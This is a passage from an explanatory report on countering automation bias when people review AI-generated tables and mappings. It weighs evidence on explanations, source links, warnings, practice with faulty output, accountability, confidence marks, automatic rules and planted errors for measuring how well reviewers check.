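In the earlier example, working out a row from scratch takes more than twice as long as reviewing the tool's answer, so many organisations will keep the answer in view and try to improve the review. The remedies act on different parts of the cost rule. Explanations and links to the source should make a row quicker to check (c). Warnings raise the checker's estimate of the chance that a row is wrong (p), while accountability and financial incentives increase the checker's loss from an error (L). Training in the subject raises the chance of spotting an error (d). Confidence marks and automatic rules direct the checker to the rows worth checking.

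Reviews give only moderate grounds for expecting these measures to help. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on health care, reports that decision aids usually improve overall performance, but that people often miss the new errors the aids introduce. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that attempts to counter the bias, including training and prompts to verify, have had little success. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies, conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable but often don't make decisions more accurate, and that the most promising approach is to get people to verify more. Eleven of those studies come from health care, and none had people check an extracted table against documents.

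### Explanations and links to the source

An explanation can help a checker find an error or persuade them that there isn't one. Suppose the tool justifies the `net_amt` row with "Both fields hold the amount of the payment". That sounds sensible but gives the checker nothing to test. If the tool instead quoted the documentation, which defines `net_amt` as the sum paid out after the fee, the checker would have evidence against the row. The maze experiments showed a similar difference. In the largest mazes, a drawn path that ran through a wall helped people, but written directions did not.

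Many explanations that researchers have tested in professional work are of the persuasive kind. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) showed 92 radiologists an AI's suggestions for mammograms, some with heatmaps that highlighted parts of the image. According to Romeo and Conti, the heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the others. The groups did not differ significantly overall, so the study is weak evidence that heatmaps do harm and no evidence that they help in general.

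Changing the form of explanations has not solved the problem of automation bias. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which Naiseh and colleagues (2023) gave 41 people screening chemotherapy prescriptions four kinds of explanation, and none made them significantly better at detecting wrong recommendations. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that explanations with little information misled psychiatrists most when the AI was wrong, whereas Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that complex ones increased mental load. Ziadeh and Knoche report similar contradictions and complain that researchers too seldom test explanations on the people who would use them.

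In a study by the National Intelligence University (2023), participants said they relied more on an AI when its recommendations were easier to explain, but they did not actually rely on it more. The university suggests that letting people choose how much explanation they get may help more than adding explanation. Ziadeh and Knoche warn that people who are given control may trust the output too much because they think it reflects their own input.

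A link to the source passage avoids some of these problems because it leads to evidence that the tool did not write. It also saves time. In the earlier example, checking a row took 2 minutes but saved only 0.93 minutes for someone who spots 31% of errors. If a link cuts the lookup to 30 seconds, the check becomes worthwhile even for that person.

The link has to lead to the right place, though. Huang and colleagues, who proposed the procedure for accountants described earlier, tested a search program that looked for the source of 18 figures in 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports. It ranked the intended page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. A rule that also looked for the right value, period and unit together on the page did no better. Finding the right page does not verify the cell in the table, as they point out, because a checker can still read last year's column.

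A link to the source also doesn't give people the knowledge they need to check a row. In the emissions study, the source table and the rules were already on the screen, which is better than a link, but only 31% of people caught the figure that broke the rules. For unfamiliar material, a link probably needs to come with definitions of terms such as "net" and "gross". If the tool writes those definitions itself, they could be wrong in the same way as the row.

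Links should in principle reduce both undercorrection and overcorrection, since a checker can use the linked evidence to confirm a correct row as easily as to find a wrong one. Experiments that measure both on mappings are hard to find. Links also don't help a checker notice that E126 is missing, because a missing row has no link.

### Warnings and awareness

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. High-risk systems include some of those used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, so a mapping of card payments would probably fall outside the article. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that this is the only psychological bias the Act names.

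Skitka's second experiment with the flight simulator tested whether awareness changes behaviour. The 144 students, working alone or in pairs, heard one of three versions of the instructions:

| What the students heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check, and people tend to over-rely on such aids and make two kinds of error | 2.59 (43%) |

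Learning about the bias reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions. Skitka reports that it also worked better than the order to check, but the evidence for that isn't firm. With 32 individuals or pairs in each group, a gap like the one between the averages, 3.31 and 2.59, would arise by chance about one time in seven. The word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions made no difference. None of the measures reduced omission errors.

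Teaching students about the bias changed their behaviour, but they still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training can't prevent the bias, which fits this result if "prevent" means remove entirely. The lesson came immediately before the task, and its effect may fade over months of checking tables. Skitka counted only omission and commission errors, so it's unclear whether the students also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions.

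Warnings also helped in a later experiment on office work. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Romeo and Conti report that participants who were told the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly. They also chose suitable candidates more often, according to Spichak (2024), in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. But unlike checking unfamiliar facts, choosing candidates leaves room for judgement, and the participants could understand the candidates' details without learning a new subject.

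Warnings seem to help much less when the material is unfamiliar. Virk and Liu put a highlighted warning on every task, and the marketers still missed many serious flaws. A warning may get someone to open the payment service's documentation, but it won't help them see that the words "after its fee" matter. It could also make them quicker to reject rows without making their judgments more accurate.

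*Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the Act makes the company that supplies a system responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. However, the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, where workload and procedures also matter. Under Article 26, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. This duty seems more useful for unfamiliar material than the duty to enable awareness.

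### Practice on wrong output and training in the subject

People may take a tool's errors more seriously after experiencing some. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and analysed results from 23 of them. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

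The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the others. In the main session, it handled 11 of 14 faults correctly, failed to announce two and misdiagnosed the last one.

| Event in the main session | Practised with missed faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
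| First fault the aid missed | 18% overlooked it | 80% overlooked it |
| Second fault the aid missed | 18% overlooked it | 22% overlooked it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters followed it | About three-quarters followed it |

Practice made a large difference the first time the aid missed a fault, although the exact percentages are uncertain because each group had about a dozen students. At the second missed fault, the warned group did almost as well as the practice group, apparently because they had learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning.

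The lesson did not carry over to wrong diagnoses, which the students had never seen in practice. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), people who had practised with false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Practice for checking tables should therefore include both wrong rows and missing rows. Someone who has practised only on wrong rows like `net_amt` may still approve a catalogue that is missing E126.

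Students who caught the false diagnosis had checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, against 49% for those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it had just looked at every reading needed to disprove it. More checking is clearly better, though a checker can open the documentation without taking it in.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, also found that failures have a particularly strong effect on what people do afterwards. This is useful if the practice errors resemble the tool's real ones. If practice errors are much more common than real ones, people may learn to distrust a good tool and start changing correct rows. Bahner and colleagues did not test for this. They measured only how well people checked the aid and how often they made the two kinds of error.

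Training in the subject may help more when the material is unfamiliar. In an experiment by Dikmen and Burns (2022), reviewed by Romeo and Conti, 40 university students evaluated loan applications with an AI, and those given information about lending relied less on its wrong predictions. This example is closer to an analyst's position than the spacecraft one, because the students were not experts and were helped by information about the subject. Kücking and colleagues (2024) likewise found that, among 210 nurses and physicians, those with training in wound care agreed less often with false AI advice. They did not assign the training, so people who chose it may have differed in other ways.

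### Accountability and pay

The best evidence that accountability helps comes from *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), in which students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable for how they flew a simulated flight, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation against other information more often. A sense of responsibility may improve checking, or careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In the recruitment experiment, stressing that participants were responsible for the decision also had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked.

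Another experiment suggests that accountability may matter most when an aid is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched for targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, except when they were accountable for their performance.

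Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support, but their review covers only studies published since 2015 and so excludes the students' experiment from 2000. Overall, the evidence is mixed, and the effect of accountability probably depends on how it is arranged. Telling analysts that they are responsible for a mapping is easy but may change nothing. They have a concrete reason to check the mapping if a colleague will recheck 20 of their rows and discuss the results with them.

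The cost rule shows how much responsibility is enough. In the earlier example of an error that loses the firm 600 minutes, an analyst who bears a twentieth of the loss has no reason to check, but one who bears more than a twelfth does. Regular feedback could plausibly close that gap without any threat of punishment. But if the analyst can't recognise the errors, more responsibility will only worry them.

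The evidence on pay fits this account. A larger bonus reduced overreliance in the mazes, where people could find the right answer with effort, but the bonus in Beck and colleagues' study of emissions figures had no meaningful effect.

Paying checkers for each error they find can reward the one who leaves the table less accurate. In the earlier example, the first checker finds seven of the ten errors and the suspicious checker finds nine, so the suspicious checker would earn more. But the suspicious checker also changes many more correct rows to wrong ones, and leaves 58 wrong rows in the table compared with the first checker's 22. A bonus should depend on the accuracy of the finished table, which someone has to measure on a sample. None of these studies tested accountability on unfamiliar tables, and only the emissions study tested pay on them.

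### Confidence marks on single rows

A tool can mark the rows where its confidence is lowest, so that the checker knows where to look. This could save time and limit overcorrection, because a checker who reads only 40 of 200 rows can't introduce errors into the other 160.

Everything depends on whether the marks fall on the wrong rows. Take the checker who misses 30% of wrong rows and spoils 10% of right ones, and a table with 10 errors:

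| What the checker reads | Errors among the rows read | Errors left | Right rows spoiled | Wrong rows in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All 200 rows | 10 | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| 40 marked rows, good marks | 8 | 4.4 | 3.2 | about 8 |
| 40 marked rows, marks no better than chance | 2 | 8.6 | 3.8 | about 12 |
| 40 marked rows, every error unmarked | 0 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

Marking the right rows for checking can turn a harmful review into a slightly useful one. If the marks are poor, the review leaves the table worse than if nobody had checked it, and the checker has no sign that anything is wrong. A better checker, who spoils only 1% of correct rows, leaves about five wrong rows whether they read the whole table or only 40 well-marked rows, but reading only the marked rows takes a fifth of the time.

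The marks are most likely to fail on the errors that matter most here. A tool that matches names and formats may well give the `net_amt` row a high score, because nothing in its name or format is unusual. Huang and colleagues warn that the probability a language model assigns to its words is not the probability that an accounting conclusion is right. An organisation can test the marks by having someone work out a sample of the unmarked rows from the documentation. If 5% of the unmarked rows are wrong in a table where 5% of all rows are wrong, the marks are no better than chance at finding errors.

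In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people put in less effort when the AI was confident, which is sensible only if the confidence is justified. Buçinca and colleagues compared their cognitive forcing designs with simpler ones, including one that showed the AI's uncertainty. People using the simpler designs, taken as a group, did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. The task was replacing ingredients in meals, so the experiment is weak evidence about checking technical tables.

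A stricter approach is to withhold the doubtful answer. Spichak describes a study by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. The researchers analysed the AI's errors and adjusted the system so that it had fewer opportunities to mislead. For a mapping, the tool could leave its least certain rows blank, and the checker would fill them in independently from the documentation. This approach works only if the organisation already knows where the tool tends to fail. The clinicians were also judging scans in their own line of work, unlike someone checking an unfamiliar mapping.

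### Rules for some rows and readers for others

Automatic rules can test anything that has a fixed form. For the error catalogue, a short program can confirm that every code in the table appears in the documentation and that every code in the documentation appears in the table. The latter test finds E126 in less than a second. Rules like these work as well on the last entry as on the first, and they raise few false alarms if they are written correctly.

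Rules that test totals can sometimes catch errors of meaning too. When a customer pays 100.00 and the service keeps 3.00, the shop's bank account receives 97.00. With the wrong mapping, the ledger shows a gross amount of 97.00 and a fee of 3.00, which implies a payout of 94.00. A rule that compares the implied payout with the bank statement flags the first payment. The checker can see that something is wrong without knowing what `net_amt` means, though someone who understands payments has to think of the rule.

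Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, propose dividing the work in this way. They had three language models, running on a personal computer, turn 49 ultrasound reports from a Canadian clinic into a table with 185 fields, and compared the results with a reference that experts had verified. The best model got 86.0% of fields right, and a research assistant working by hand got 98.4%.

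The model's accuracy varied with the kind of field. The expected errors in the last column follow from the paper's figures:

| Kind of field | Fields in each report | Model's accuracy | Expected errors in each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 97.3% | 0.05 |
| Number | 6 | 92.7% | 0.4 |
| Free text | 19 | 80.0% | 3.8 |
| Category from a fixed list | 157 | 77.3% | 36 |

The model's mistakes in dates and numbers were mostly mechanical, such as failing to split a nodule's three dimensions across three fields. Rules can catch many of these. In the text and category fields, the model mishandled negation or chose the wrong term from the list, and the result still looked like a valid entry. The assistant's mistakes were mostly data-entry slips, including the same failure to split measurements, so rules would help check human work too.

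Li and colleagues suggest using rules to check the structured fields and having people read the ones that need interpretation. The idea is sound, but the table shows that it would have saved little time in this case. Text and category fields contain about 99% of the expected errors, but they also make up 96% of the fields, so a person who checked them all would skip only eight fields in each report. Dividing the work by field type saves much time only when rules can check many of the fields, as may be the case in a mapping full of dates, identifiers and unit conversions.

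The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. The overall figure is 86%, but the four kinds average about 78% when weighted by the number of fields, so the researchers probably calculated them on different bases. The model would have made about 26 errors in each report by the overall figure and about 40 by the breakdown, while the assistant made about three. Reviewers of the model's draft would have had to catch about 89% to 93% of its mistakes to match the assistant, which is more than dependent checkers managed in any of the coding studies described earlier. With this model, the clinic would probably have done better to let the assistant work alone. A stronger model could change that, and the researchers did not test their proposed division of work with reviewers.

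An organisation could divide the work by document instead of by field. The best model's accuracy fell below 65% on a few reports because they had unusual layouts or many negative or conditional findings. Li and colleagues warn that a reviewer who expects occasional errors could overlook a report with a third of its entries wrong, and they propose reviewing such reports in full. An analyst could likewise read every row that comes from a badly formatted appendix and sample the rest. Asking the model to concentrate on seven critical fields raised its average accuracy only from 87.0% to 88.8%, so better instructions were not a substitute for sorting documents this way.

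This is one of the few studies here that used factual extraction with a fixed right answer. It measured the errors of the model and the assistant, but didn't measure how well people catch the model's errors when they see its draft.

### Planted errors

A manager can find out how well the checking works by putting known errors into a table before the review. *EduPanel* did this with its ratings of teaching videos. Software testers use the same method to estimate how many faults remain in a program.

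Suppose someone plants 20 errors in the mapping, and the checker finds 14 of them along with 7 errors that the tool really made. The checker's detection rate is 14/20, or 70%. If they find real errors at the same rate, then

estimated real errors = 7 / 0.70 = 10

and about three real errors remain. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough. The true detection rate could easily lie anywhere between 48% and 85%, which would leave between one and eight errors.

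The planted errors also have to be the same kind as the real ones. In the emissions study, people caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and 31% of numbers that broke the definition rules. If the manager plants only misspellings and the checker finds 82% of them, the manager would estimate from the 7 real errors found that one or two remain. But if the real errors are all like `net_amt` and the checker catches 31% of those, about 16 remain. Some planted errors should therefore be confusions such as net for gross, and some should be deletions, since a checker who is good at spotting wrong rows may never notice a missing one.

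Planting errors makes errors more common, and the baggage-scan experiment described earlier suggests that people find common errors more easily than rare ones. Planted errors may therefore keep a checker alert, but the detection rate they produce will overstate how well the checker does on tables without planted errors.

Planted errors measure only undercorrection. To measure overcorrection, the manager needs to count how many rows the checker changes among those someone else has already confirmed. Fifty such rows may be too few. The checker who repairs seven of ten errors does more harm than good if they spoil more than 3.7% of the correct rows. A checker who spoils rows at that rate still has a 15% chance of changing none of 50 confirmed rows, and about a 2% chance of changing none of 100.

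Whoever plants the errors has to keep a list of them and restore the original rows before the mapping goes into use. Otherwise, any planted errors the checker missed will end up in the ledger.
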